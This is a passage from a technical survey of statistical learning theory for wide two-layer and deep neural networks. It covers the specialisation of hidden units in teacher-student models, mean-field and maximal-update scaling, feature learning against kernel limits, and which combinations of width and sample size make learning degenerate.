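An efficient algorithm reaches the optimal error for this teacher. It alternates between correcting its estimate of S with the labels and removing noise from the estimate's eigenvalues, and its error matched the formula closely at d = 100 and d = 200. With k = d/2 and noise-free labels, a single run of gradient descent from random weights had almost exactly twice the optimal error, and averaging the predictions of 64 runs brought the error close to the optimum. A random draw from the posterior also has twice the optimal error, so Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior in this case. With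 noisy labels, the error of the averaged predictions stayed above the optimum. In one noisy experiment, all runs converged to the same function once n exceeded about 0.3d², so averaging no longer helped.

### General activation functions: a quadratic phase, then specialisation

Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to other activation functions and to deeper networks, again in the matched setting. With on the order of d² examples, the optimal student learns the teacher's linear component completely and can learn part of the quadratic component. The cubic and higher components have too many entries to estimate individually, so the student can learn them only by finding the hidden units.

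Suppose the readout weights have mean zero and variance one. The optimal error is then

(μ₂²/2)·(1 − R₂) + Σ (μₘ²/m!)·(1 − average of v²·Q(v)ᵐ), summed over m ≥ 3.

R₂ measures how well the student's quadratic component matches the teacher's. Q(v) is the overlap between a teacher unit with readout weight v and the matching student unit. Below a threshold sample size, Q(v) is zero for every v, so the teacher's cubic and higher components act as noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or random signs. Above the threshold, Q(v) becomes positive for some units and the student learns their components of every degree at once.

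For an odd activation function, μ₂ is zero, so the student has nothing new to learn during the universal phase. With erf(z) units and noise-free labels, once n is well above d, the error stays at 0.040 until n reaches the threshold. A linear fit remains optimal throughout, so the scaling is degenerate even when n is a fixed small fraction of d². For ReLU, the error falls during the universal phase as the student learns the quadratic part.

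Barbier and colleagues are inconsistent about how the universal phase compares with kernels when there is a quadratic part. They write in the main text that the network does better than kernel regression, but in a figure caption they equate the error of a quadratic-only algorithm with that of a well-tuned kernel. The calculation for squared units supports the main text, at least when k is not much larger than d.

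The formulas were tested on networks drawn from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampling method. The sampler started at the teacher's own weights, because it might never find the specialised state from a random start. The errors agreed closely with the theory at d = 200 and k = 100. In a similar test with d = 150 and k = 75, a frozen network with 33,750 random hidden units did worse than the optimal network, although it had about three times as many trainable parameters.

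### Where the threshold lies

The formulas become simple for one hidden layer with Gaussian weights, equal readout weights and an odd activation function. The posterior then concentrates on the overlap Q that maximises

−(n/kd) · ln(λ + E(Q)) + Q + ln(1 − Q),

where λ is the noise variance and E(Q) = Σ (μₘ²/m!)·(1 − Qᵐ), summed over m ≥ 3, is the test error at overlap Q. The first term rewards weights that account better for the labels. The rest, Q + ln(1 − Q), is negative and reflects how rare such weights are under the prior. Specialisation begins with a jump, for the same reason as in the soft committee machine with erf units.

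For erf(z) units, the threshold depends strongly on the noise.

| Noise variance | Examples per hidden weight at the threshold | Examples for d = 200, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 35,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 112,000 |

At noise variance 0.01, Q jumps from 0 to about 0.86 and the error falls from 0.040 to 0.016. Without noise, the error falls to zero. The threshold number of examples per weight does not depend on k/d, so widening teacher and student together raises the required sample size only in proportion to the number of weights.

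When the teacher's readout weights are unequal, the student first learns the hidden units with the largest weights. Barbier and colleagues studied a teacher whose readout weights had two possible magnitudes, one three times the other. They found two transitions, with a much larger drop in error at the first. Gaussian readout weights produce a continuous sequence of transitions.

In networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian readout weights, the first layer specialises before the second. The student can also learn the product of the two weight matrices partly independently of either matrix. For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues restrict the theory to activation functions without linear or quadratic parts. Under this restriction, all layers specialise at the same sample size, and a deeper teacher requires more examples per layer.

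None of these formulas for general activation functions has a complete proof. They rest on the replica method and the assumption that the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian at a new input. For one hidden layer and an activation function with no quadratic part, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their theory is exact and give a partial proof. With a quadratic part, the theory may be an approximation. For squared units and k below about d, their numerical solution gives positive overlaps, although the rigorous result rules out specialisation. The discrepancy in the quantity they maximise is at most about 1 percent, so numerical error could also explain it.

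### Finding the units one after another

Nguyen and Barbier study a teacher whose units decline in importance from one to the next. Under their condition, unit i is recovered only if (n/d)·vᵢ², divided by the sum of the noise variance and the optimal error, exceeds a threshold of about 42 for erf(z) units.

Suppose the noise variance is 0.01. Before the student finds any unit, the optimal error is 0.040, so the noise variance and error add up to 0.05. A unit with 10 percent of the total squared readout weight becomes recoverable at n = 21d. A unit with 0.1 percent would need n = 2,100d if the error stayed the same, but somewhat less in practice because finding the stronger units lowers the error.

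The number of recoverable units is the teacher's effective width, k_c. If the readout weights fall as i^(−β), with β above 1/2, the condition gives k_c proportional to (n/d)^(1/2β) until the student has found every unit. Each recovered unit still contributes an error of order d/n, because the student knows its direction only approximately. The missed units contribute their squared readout weights, which add up to no more than the same order. The optimal error is therefore of order k_c·d/n, which gives two scaling laws:

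error ∝ (n/d)^(1/2β − 1) while the student is still finding units,

error ∝ kd/n once it has found all of them.

With β = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable units and halves the error. Once n is well above k²d, quadrupling the data divides the error by four.

Nguyen and Barbier derived these results by removing one unit at a time and calculating its effect on the rest, a heuristic method from statistical physics. They proved one of the method's two main assumptions when the readout weights are equal. Their simulations agreed well with the formula for the optimal error, but the sampler started with the recoverable units already in place, so the simulations don't show that a student can reach that error from random weights.

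They also trained students with Adam on a teacher with 100 units, 200 input coordinates and β = 1. No student was wider than the teacher. With two examples per teacher weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than one with 100 units, and at several sample sizes the error rose beyond a critical width. The error of students with about k_c units followed the predicted scaling laws but stayed slightly above the optimal error.

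With the teacher fixed, extra width clearly hurts here, even though the student never has more units than the teacher. Nguyen and Barbier attribute this to overfitting, because the additional units fit noise in directions that the data cannot determine. A Bayesian student with all 100 units still reaches the optimal error, so width alone is not the cause. The Bayesian student averages over those directions, which a student that ends training with a single setting of the weights cannot do.

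### What training finds in a reasonable time

For teachers whose readout weights are all equal or take a few distinct values, specialisation becomes optimal at a much smaller sample size than training needs to find it easily. Barbier and colleagues started Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random weights instead of the teacher's. The error quickly fell to the level of the universal phase and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with d.

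Adam behaved similarly. In one experiment with equal teacher readout weights and very little noise, it trained on ten examples per hidden weight, far more than the optimal student needs. Its error still stalled at the level of the universal phase for tanh(2z) units and at twice that level for ReLU units. As before, the number of steps needed to escape grew exponentially with d.

For teachers with Gaussian readout weights, the tests gave no clear evidence of such a barrier, but Barbier and colleagues consider them inconclusive. Cui and colleagues' near-perfect student learned from a teacher of this kind with d = 30, where even an exponential waiting time could be short, so learning could still fail at larger d.

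Extra width can help a student stuck on the plateau. Barbier and colleagues used Adam to train students wider than their ReLU teacher, which had 100 units, with d = 200 and n = 160,000. A student with 500 units did about as well as the average prediction of five networks sampled from the plateau. Averaging s such networks gives an error of (s + 1)/s times the universal level, so the factor falls from 2 for a student with 100 units to 1.2 for the student with 500. More width brings the error closer to the universal level, but these students did not get below it in a reasonable time.

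Zhou and colleagues analysed online gradient descent for a teacher and student of the same width, proportional to d, with equal, fixed readout weights. Early in training, every overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit remains of order 1/√d, but the student still learns the linear and quadratic components because many small overlaps together can match them. The loss during this stage can be predicted from a few averages over all the units.

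Specialisation begins much later, after a number of steps of order

kʳ/(log k)^(r − 2),

where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation function's Hermite expansion. For tanh and erf, r is 3, so the number of steps is of order k³/log k. ReLU has no cubic part, so r is 4 and the number is of order k⁴/(log k)². Each step consumes one example, while the optimal student needs only order k² examples in total. The ratio between the two therefore grows without bound as the networks widen.

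The higher-degree terms act slowly because they depend on high powers of the overlaps, which are tiny at the start. Zhou and colleagues found that learning the linear and quadratic components first speeds up specialisation by removing some of the random fluctuation in the gradients, an effect they call quadratic shielding. This changes the time to specialise by a constant factor, not by a power of k.

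These times are polynomial in k, whereas Barbier and colleagues observed exponential ones. The results are compatible because Barbier and colleagues reused a fixed training set of order d² examples, while the online student receives new examples for as long as it trains. A student with more data can thus avoid a search that would otherwise take exponentially long.

Squared units are easier to train because the student never has to specialise. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* studies such students with a weight penalty, a width k that can differ from the teacher's width k₀, and n of order d². If k is large enough, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps) reaches the best penalised fit among all matrices that a network of any width could represent. Some widths below d are already large enough, and widening the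 student further doesn't change the fit. A narrower student can get stuck at a higher training loss.

With noisy labels, the test error can rise and then fall as the sample size increases, peaking near the sample size where the student can just fit every label. For noise-free labels and a vanishing penalty, the paper gives an expression for the sample size at which the student recovers the teacher exactly. This sample size depends on both k and k₀. The derivation replaces the products of input coordinates with Gaussian variables of the same covariance and makes simplifying assumptions about late training. Numerical experiments support the predictions, but there is no full proof yet.

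A result that Maillard and colleagues cite from a 2020 paper by Sarao Mannelli and co-authors covers a teacher with a fixed number k₀ of squared units. Gradient descent on a student wider than d recovers this teacher exactly once n exceeds

(k₀ + 1)d − k₀(k₀ + 1)/2.

For d = 100 and k₀ = 3, this comes to 394 examples. A fixed kernel would have to estimate 5,050 quadratic terms, so even a student more than 30 times as wide as its teacher can need far less data than a kernel.

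## Output scalings under which infinitely wide networks still learn features

Under standard scaling, the hidden units of a wide network barely move during training because the output is multiplied by 1/√k. If we instead divide the output by k and raise the learning rate to match, every unit changes substantially, however many units there are. This also changes how width affects the test error.

### The same calculation with a different divisor

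Under mean-field scaling, a two-layer network computes

f(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ vᵢσ(zᵢ(x)), with zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x/√d,

and starts from the same Gaussian weights as before. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

dvᵢ/dt = −(η/k) · Σⱼ rⱼ σ(zᵢ(xⱼ)),

dwᵢ/dt = −(η/k) · Σⱼ rⱼ vᵢ σ′(zᵢ(xⱼ)) xⱼ/√d.

If η = 1, each unit and the output change at a rate of order 1/k, so training takes time proportional to k. Setting η = k cancels the factor 1/k in both rates. Each unit then moves by order one and changes the output by order 1/k, so the k units together change it by order one.

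With this learning rate, the output follows the same equation as under standard scaling, df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ)rⱼ, and the kernel Θ has the same formula and starting value. But the hidden units move far enough to change Θ, so the kernel at the end of training depends on the labels.

The earlier example trained a ReLU network on one input with squared length d and label 1. Under standard scaling with k = 10,000, training changes the input z of an active unit to about z + v/100. Under mean-field scaling, training changes it to about 1.3z + 0.83v at any large width, and 18 percent of the initially active units switch off. Θ at this input rises from 1 to about 2.2.

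A Bayesian student needs a matching change in its noise level. Dividing the output by k makes functions drawn from the prior shrink as 1/√k, so we also let the noise variance shrink, from λ to λ/k. To leading order, the labels then multiply the prior density of wᵢ by a constant times

exp[½(a·sᵢ)²], with a = (K_W + λI)⁻¹y,

where sᵢ again lists the unit's outputs on the training inputs. The corresponding exponent under standard scaling had a factor 1/k, which made it vanish. In the earlier example with label 2 and λ = 0.1, a unit that receives z = 2 became 1.7 percent more probable at k = 1,000. Here it becomes almost three times as probable at any large width.

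K_W is an average over units whose distribution the labels have changed, and that distribution also depends on K_W, so we have to solve for both together. Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, compare this to a bakery in an economy. One bakery barely affects the economy but responds to it, and the economy consists of such businesses.

To illustrate the idea, they also trained a wide two-layer network on two-dimensional inputs, froze it as a background, and trained 2,048 single units against it, each independently. Plotted by their two incoming weights, these units formed the same cloverleaf-shaped cloud as the units trained together, and a network built from them had a similar loss. So units can be independent of one another, given the background, and still form a structure suited to the task.

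### Lazy training as a matter of output scale

Width and output scale have separate effects on how far the hidden units move. Write the output as

f(x) = α · (1/√k) · Σᵢ vᵢσ(zᵢ(x)),

and set the learning rate to 1/α², so that the output still changes at a rate of order one. Each unit's input then moves by about 1/(α√k). Standard scaling has α = 1, and mean-field scaling has α = 1/√k.

A network of only 100 units with α = 100 therefore moves its units by about 0.1 percent, as little as a network of a million units under standard scaling. Researchers call such training "lazy" and the opposite case "rich". Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) recount the history of this distinction in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Chizat and co-authors found in 2019 that changing the output scale could strengthen or weaken feature learning in any network. In small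 experiments in 2020, Geiger and co-authors found that setting α = α₀/√k, with α₀ fixed, gave similar feature learning and similar losses at different widths. This agrees with the formula, which gives a movement of about 1/α₀ per unit at every width.

A large α also makes the untrained network's output large. Experimenters often subtract this starting output, so that every network begins training from zero.

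### Every stable scaling gives a kernel or features, never both

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, asked which other scalings are possible. They considered fully connected networks of any depth and varied three things as powers of the width: the factor multiplying each layer's weights, the size of the starting weights, and the learning rate. They call a scaling unstable if the hidden units' inputs or the network's output grow without bound as the width increases, and trivial if training no longer changes the network's function in the infinite-width limit.

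They proved that every other scaling in this family has exactly one of two limits. In a feature-learning limit, the last hidden layer's outputs change during training. In a kernel limit, the network's function evolves by gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

The two-layer calculation makes this plausible. If the output is divided by kᵃ and the learning rate is k^(2a−1), the output changes at a rate of order one and each unit moves by about k^(a−1). For any a below 1, this movement shrinks to zero as k grows, and the limit is a kernel. With a = ¾, for example, the movement is about 10 percent at k = 10,000 and 1 percent at k = 100,000,000. For a above 1, the movement grows without bound, and a learning rate small enough to prevent this leaves the output unchanged in the limit, so only a = 1 gives feature learning.

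| Network with one hidden layer | Learning rate | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling (output divided by √k) | constant | fixed kernel |
| Common software default (starting readout weights of size 1/√k) | constant | unstable |
| Common software default | proportional to 1/k | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field scaling (output divided by k) | proportional to k | feature learning |

The software default puts the factor 1/√k in the initial readout weights instead of in the output formula. At a constant learning rate, each of the k readout weights moves by order one, and their combined effect makes the output grow without bound as k increases. Reducing the learning rate to order 1/k prevents this but leaves the hidden weights almost unchanged.

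For deeper networks, Yang and Hu propose the maximal-update scaling, which lets every layer's weights change as much as possible without a blow-up. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to mean-field scaling. When they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of width k on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/k under the software default but stayed constant under the maximal-update scaling.

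The classification applies only when the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu point out that it therefore does not contradict a known case where a network with a large learning rate leaves the kernel regime after a time proportional to log k.

### Two tasks that depend on learned features

Yang and Hu computed the infinite-width feature-learning limit for two practical tasks. In the first, Word2Vec, a network learns a vector for each word from unlabelled text, so that similar words get similar vectors. The test is to complete analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". In the second, a network must classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot data set after seeing only a few labelled examples. It first trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one in a few gradient steps.

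On both tasks, the infinite feature-learning network did better than the kernel limits and the finite networks. The finite networks approached its performance as they widened.

The kernel limit is especially unsuitable for Word2Vec because the word vectors are the network's hidden layer, which stays essentially random in that limit. When Yang and Hu plotted the vectors for large American cities and states, the kernel network's vectors had no visible order. The feature-learning networks separated cities from states, more clearly at infinite width than at width 64. Yang and Hu chose these tasks because they require learned features, so the results do not show how often a kernel would be good enough on other tasks.

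### Networks of different widths that learn the same function

Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks of practical size behave like the feature-learning limit. They used the maximal-update scaling and trained mostly on fresh data to limit overfitting to repeated examples.

On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, convolutional networks with 128 channels were essentially consistent with the infinite-width limit for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, they needed about 512 channels to stay consistent with the limit for four passes. Transformers, the networks behind language models, needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Practitioners already commonly used widths in this range.

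Besides having similar average losses, wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test inputs, and their hidden units had similar distributions. The transformers also had similar attention matrices, which determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others.

On the harder tasks, the networks behaved alike early in training, and then the narrower ones fell behind first. Part of the gap was random variation from the starting weights, which averaging several networks removes. But the average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. This remaining gap, which Vyas and colleagues call the "bias of narrower width", was much larger than the random part.

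As in the fixed-teacher comparison, only the student widens, but here width helps because networks under maximal-update scaling approach a limit that still learns features. The earlier convolutional networks under standard scaling eventually got worse as they widened because they were approaching a limit that performs worse.

When networks reused a training set of 200,000 images, the gaps in test performance still shrank towards zero as the width grew. But Vyas and colleagues warn that overfitting to repeated data can break the rule that wider is better. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were noisy, the networks clearly overfitted as training went on.

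Petrini and colleagues showed in image experiments that feature learning does not always outperform a kernel. A wider network can therefore outperform a narrower one of the same kind while both perform worse than a kernel.

### When random variation dominates the error

The width a network needs to match its infinite-width limit also depends on the amount of data. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, using ReLU networks learning a polynomial of a single direction in the input. For each combination of output scale α, width and sample size n, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 random starts.

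Lazy networks always had a higher error than the infinite-width kernel. Almost all of the gap came from the random starting weights, and averaging 20 networks removed most of it. Rich networks had a lower error than the kernel over an intermediate range of sample sizes, but a higher error with enough data.

The sample size n at which random variation made up half of the test error grew only as √k, where k is the network's width. Two estimates explain this. The kernel varies between random starts with a variance of order 1/k, which adds an error of the same order. The infinite-width error on this task falls as 1/n². The two errors are equal when n is of order √k.

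The exponent is specific to this task. If the infinite-width error fell as n^(−β), the same argument would give a sample size of order k^(1/β). For β = ½, this is k², so a modest width would be enough for a large data set. Slow learning curves, which are common on real data, therefore make finite-width variation a smaller problem.

Feature learning delays the point at which variation between random initializations dominates. As the network trains, its kernel gains a component that is aligned with the target and nearly the same for every initialization, so the random part of the kernel matters less. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed that regression with each network's final kernel reproduced that network's error.

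### Infinite width and polynomial width can learn the same targets

These experiments don't show whether an infinitely wide feature-learning network can learn everything that smaller networks can, or perhaps more. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) proved in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that, on a coarse scale, both can learn the same things.

Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and all 2ᵈ lists are equally likely. The target takes values between −1 and 1. The student is a Bayesian network of fixed depth with Gaussian weights, biases and mean-field scaling. Its activation function must be bounded and non-polynomial, with a bounded slope, so tanh qualifies but ReLU does not. The posterior reweights each network by exp(−kβ · training error), where β stays fixed as k grows.

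In the theorem, "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of d. For a family of targets, one for each d, these statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide student learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A student of some polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it with an error that tends to zero.

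A network in the kernel limit has no such guarantee. For example, a small network can compute a target that is the product of half the input coordinates. With 20 coordinates there are 184,756 such products, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. A kernel that treats all these products alike needs a comparable number of examples, whereas the mean-field student needs only polynomially many.

The proof measures how hard a target is by the chance that a random network from the prior computes it to a given accuracy. This chance falls roughly as exp(−sk) with the width k, so s is roughly the negative log of the chance divided by the number of hidden units. Vaintrob and Hänni call s the reduced entropy. The student can learn the target from polynomially many examples exactly when s is polynomial in d.

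The proof that a small network implies a small s copies the small network into a wide one. If the small network has 10 hidden units and the wide one has 10,000, each unit gets 1,000 near-copies. Because the output is an average over units, the wide network computes almost the same function. With one hidden layer, each copy has only d + 2 weights to match, including its bias and readout weight, so matching is no harder per unit when there are more copies.

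The proof in the other direction starts with an infinitely wide network and selects polynomially many of its units. Sampling alone is not enough, because the training data might weakly influence the units in a very large number of directions. Vaintrob and Hänni therefore keep each sampled unit's behaviour in the few directions where a layer's kernel is large, and replace its behaviour in the many directions where the kernel is small with fresh noise from the prior. They prove that this barely changes the output on any of the 2ᵈ inputs. The resulting networks have few enough parameters that a low training error on polynomially many examples implies a low test error.

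By the theorem, making a mean-field student infinitely wide cannot raise the number of examples it needs to learn a target from polynomial to super-polynomial. But the number can still increase greatly while remaining polynomial. For example, a narrow student might need d² examples and an infinitely wide one d⁶, which for d = 100 is 10,000 versus a trillion. The exponents in the bounds also grow with the number of layers, so the bounds are useless in practice for deep networks.

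The theorem has two other gaps that matter for real training. It compares infinite width with some polynomial width, and leaves the widths in between to a companion paper. It also assumes that the student samples from the posterior, and does not show that gradient descent would find the same solutions in a reasonable time.

### How width changes the number of examples

For simple targets, we can estimate the powers that the theorem leaves open. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, also start from the probability that a network drawn from the prior matches the target. They compare several ways the hidden units could produce the match and take the most probable one. Its negative log-probability, multiplied by the noise variance, gives a lower estimate of the sample size at which learning begins.

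Suppose the target is the cubic He₃(w*·x), which depends on one direction w*, and the student is a two-layer network under standard scaling. If M units align with w*, the penalty for turning their weight vectors is about Md, since each vector has d entries. Their readout weights must then be about √k/M for the output to be of order one, which adds a penalty of about k/M. The total, Md + k/M, is smallest at M = √(k/d), where it is about √(kd).

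The table compares this with the case where no unit adapts, as in the kernel limit, and the case where every unit responds somewhat more strongly to the target's direction. The entries omit constants and assume the noise variance does not change with k.

| Behaviour of the hidden units | Standard scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None adapts | d³ | kd³ |
| All respond more strongly to w* | (kd)^(3/4) | kd^(3/4) |
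| Some align with w* | √(kd) | k√d |

Under standard scaling, the estimated threshold for d = 100 is 100 examples at k = 100 and 1,000 at k = 10,000. It grows as √k until k reaches d⁵ (ten billion), where it equals the kernel's threshold of a million examples. So widening the student with a fixed teacher raises the required sample size well before the network reaches its kernel limit. In experiments with erf units, the threshold grew in proportion to d, as predicted, when k and d grew together, and the number of aligned units grew as √(k/d).

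Under mean-field scaling, aligning some of the units is the most probable way to fit the teacher under the prior at every width, so the network never becomes lazy. But the threshold is √k times as high as under standard scaling, because the aligned units need readout weights of about k/M to produce the same output, and this makes a match much less probable under the prior.

This does not contradict the theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni, because their student's noise variance effectively shrinks as 1/k. Making the same change here removes k from the mean-field estimate and leaves √d. For d = 100, that gives 10 examples, implausibly few for finding a direction with 100 coordinates. Rubin and colleagues warn that their lower estimate can become uninformative under mean-field scaling or with very little noise, because a network may fit the training examples without learning the target. Changing the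 output scale without changing the noise can thus require many more examples, but their method does not determine how many a student needs when its noise is scaled to match.

Width can also determine which layer learns. For the same cubic target and a network with two hidden layers of widths k₁ and k₂, Rubin and colleagues find two competitive patterns under standard scaling. In one, some first-layer units align with w* and the whole second layer responds weakly to the cubic, with a penalty of (k₁k₂d)^(1/3). In the other, the first layer stays random and some second-layer units align with w*, with a penalty of √(k₂d). The second pattern has the smaller penalty once k₁ exceeds about √(k₂d). In their experiments, widening the first layer shifted learning from the first layer to the second. A layer can therefore stop adapting because it is too wide, while the network still learns features.

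### Limits with a fixed amount of data

Most positive results for mean-field scaling assume a fixed amount of data as the width goes to infinity. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, warn that such limits are "overly optimistic" about performance when there is a lot of data relative to the model's size. An infinitely wide network can fit any finite training set perfectly, but a real network runs out of capacity when trained on enough examples. The narrow networks that fell behind on ImageNet and language are probably examples of this.

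Lauditi and colleagues therefore also let width, input dimension and sample size grow in proportion, though only for deep networks with linear units. They tracked the singular values of the hidden weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. In a random matrix these values fill a continuous range, and training can push a few outside that range as the network learns particular directions. Under maximal-update scaling, these values left the range at similar times in networks of different widths, whereas the timing depended strongly on width under standard scaling.

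In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with maximal-update scaling, the same few singular values separated from the rest, and they changed in similar ways at widths of 256 and 2,048. But on tasks with many possible outputs, such as classifying ImageNet images or predicting the next word, training changed the whole range of singular values. For such tasks, a theory that follows only a few learned directions is incomplete, even if the output scaling lets every hidden unit change.

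## Mapping the degenerate scalings

Each result so far holds for particular growth rates of the width k, the sample size n and the input dimension d. We can put them on one map by writing k = d^κ and n = d^ν. If d = 10,000, for example, κ = 1 means 10,000 hidden units and ν = 1.5 means one million examples.

The map below covers the matched setting, where teacher and student widen together, so it does not cover a wide student with a narrow teacher. It assumes one hidden layer, standard scaling, Gaussian weights in both layers, label noise of fixed variance and an odd activation function such as tanh. "Calculation" means a formula from statistical physics without a complete proof.

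| Width | Sample size | Degenerate? |
|---|---|---|
| fixed, at least two units | ν = 1 | no, above a threshold value of n/d (calculation) |
| 0 < κ < 1 | 1 ≤ ν < 1 + κ | yes (calculation) |
| κ = 1 | ν < 3/2 | yes (proof) |
| κ = 1 | 3/2 ≤ ν < 2 | yes (calculation), but no proof |
| κ = 1 | ν = 2 | no, above a threshold value of n/kd (calculation) |
| κ ≤ 1 | ν > 1 + κ | no (calculation) |
| κ > 1 | ν below both 5/4 and (1 + κ)/2 | yes (proof) |
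| κ > 1 | ν < κ/2 | yes (proof) |
| κ > 1 | any other ν below 1 + κ | undecided, probably yes |
| κ > 1 | ν > 1 + κ | undecided, probably no |

The known answers all agree with the rule that a scaling is degenerate if n is much smaller than kd, the number of hidden weights. The line n = kd corresponds to ν = 1 + κ.

A count of the teacher's weights suggests the rule also holds for widths far above d. The teacher's degree-m component has about dᵐ/m! entries. If the teacher has many more weights than that, the entries can behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers, and a fixed kernel loses little by estimating them separately. If the teacher has far fewer weights, a student that finds the hidden units needs far fewer examples than the kernel. With d = 100 and k = 1,000, the 100,000 hidden weights outnumber the 5,050 quadratic entries but not the 171,700 cubic ones. This argument is only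 a heuristic, because the theories of specialisation assume widths of order d or smaller.

### Between one million and 100 million examples

The 2025 theorem of Camilli and colleagues bounds how much the information per example changes when a linear model replaces the network. For d = k = 10,000, the bound is, up to an unspecified constant, 0.03 at n = 10,000, 0.14 at n = 100,000 and 1.1 at n = 1,000,000, so it is useful only well below one million examples. No theorem covers the sample sizes between that range and 100 million, the number of hidden weights in the teacher.

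The results at the two ends still constrain the middle. More data cannot raise the Bayes-optimal error, because a method can always discard the extra examples. At the lower end, once n is well above d, the error settles at the value for a student that knows only the teacher's linear component. At the upper end, Barbier and colleagues give a formula for the error at n = αd² and note that, as α goes to zero, this error approaches the same value. A sample size that grows faster than d but slower than d² eventually lies between the two ends, so its error must approach that value too.

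The whole gap is therefore degenerate if their formula is correct, but the formula still lacks a complete proof. The corresponding formula for squared hidden units has been proved except at k/d = 1, so the same argument rules out learning the quadratic component from far fewer than d² samples.

Nguyen and Barbier reach the same conclusion with a different heuristic argument. Their theory requires only that k is proportional to d and n is much larger than d, so it applies inside the gap. They find that the nonlinear outputs of all the unrecoverable units together act as Gaussian noise. The labels are then as informative as noisier labels from a smaller teacher that has only the recoverable units.

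Their condition also shows how the linear description begins to fail. For erf(z) units and noise variance 0.01, a unit with readout weight v becomes recoverable at about

n = 2.1 · kd/v².

Among 10,000 Gaussian readout weights, the largest usually has a magnitude of about 4, so the first unit becomes recoverable at around 14 million examples. At 20 million, the best student can recover about 12 units, which account for 1.5 percent of the variance of the teacher's output. At 50 million, it can recover at least 400 units, which account for about 24 percent. The prediction therefore stays almost linear through much of the gap, and the nonlinear part then emerges gradually.

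The upper limit in the 2025 theorem, d^(3/2), has the same exponent as the number of examples needed to detect that the teacher is nonlinear, which is a different task. Estimating D unknown coefficients separately takes on the order of D examples, but testing whether they are all zero takes only about √D, because a test can combine weak evidence from the roughly n²/2 pairs among n examples. For d = 10,000, the cubic component has about 170 billion coefficients, so a test needs on the order of 400,000 examples. The test shows that the teacher has a cubic component but doesn't determine that component well enough to improve predictions. The matching exponents may be a coincidence, since the theorem bounds the information per example, not the total.

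### Activation functions with a quadratic part

Both reduction theorems assume an odd activation function, which rules out a quadratic part. A quadratic part would make a proof harder because a test could detect the teacher's nonlinearity when n is only of order d. At d = 10,000, the quadratic part has only about 50 million entries, and a test can detect it from about 7,000 examples, although it has almost no effect on the best prediction at that sample size.

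The error can also fall inside the gap if the teacher has a quadratic part. A fixed kernel can capture at most a fraction 2n/d² of that part, which is 2 percent at one million examples and 20 percent at ten million. For ReLU, the quadratic part accounts for about 23 percent of the variance, so with ten million examples a fixed nonlinear kernel could reduce the error by up to about 5 percent of the variance, which a purely linear model cannot do.

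If k grows more slowly than d, a quadratic component gives the network an advantage over a kernel even when the hidden units can't be identified. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the matrix defining this component has about one million free parameters, so the best student should need on the order of one million examples, while a kernel needs about 50 million.

The map describes the best possible error, but practical training can remain linear for longer. Nguyen and Barbier point out that finding a single purely cubic unit in strong noise is equivalent to tensor PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction in a noisy three-dimensional array. Known efficient algorithms for tensor PCA need a stronger signal than the optimal method.

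### How wide a teacher must be to look like a Gaussian process

At a fixed list of inputs, a very wide teacher is a draw from a Gaussian process, and regression with the limiting kernel K is then Bayes-optimal. To find a sufficient width when n grows, hold the hidden weights W fixed. The labels are then Gaussian with covariance K_W + λI, where λ is the noise variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart, is at most

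(sum of the squared entries of K_W − K) / (2λ²)

between these labels and those of the limiting Gaussian process. The matrix has n² entries, and each differs from its limit by about 1/√k. Averaged over W, the divergence is therefore at most of order n²/(λ²k), and averaging the distributions over W cannot increase it. A width much larger than n² is thus enough, whatever the input dimension.

The requirement k ≫ n² is probably far from necessary. The 2023 theorem of Camilli and colleagues requires only k ≫ n²/d when n is at least d, but n must also be well below d^(5/4). The theorem also assumes that the activation function is odd and that the teacher's output passes through a bounded function before the noise is added. The weight count would require only k ≫ n/d. For d = 10,000 and n = 30,000, k would have to be much larger than 900 million, 90,000 and 3 under the three conditions, respectively.

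For widths above d, the table uses the 2023 theorem, even though the 2025 theorem allows n up to d^(3/2) instead of d^(5/4). The 2025 bound depends only on the smallest layer, so it appears to cover wide networks too, but one step in its proof assumes that all the layer sizes grow in proportion.

### Convergence rates for random networks

Several quantitative central limit theorems describe how quickly a random network approaches its Gaussian process as its width k grows. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) shows that at a single input the difference between the two distributions shrinks as 1/k, and that this rate is optimal. The fourth moment of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is (3 + 15/k) times the squared variance, so it approaches the Gaussian value at the same rate.

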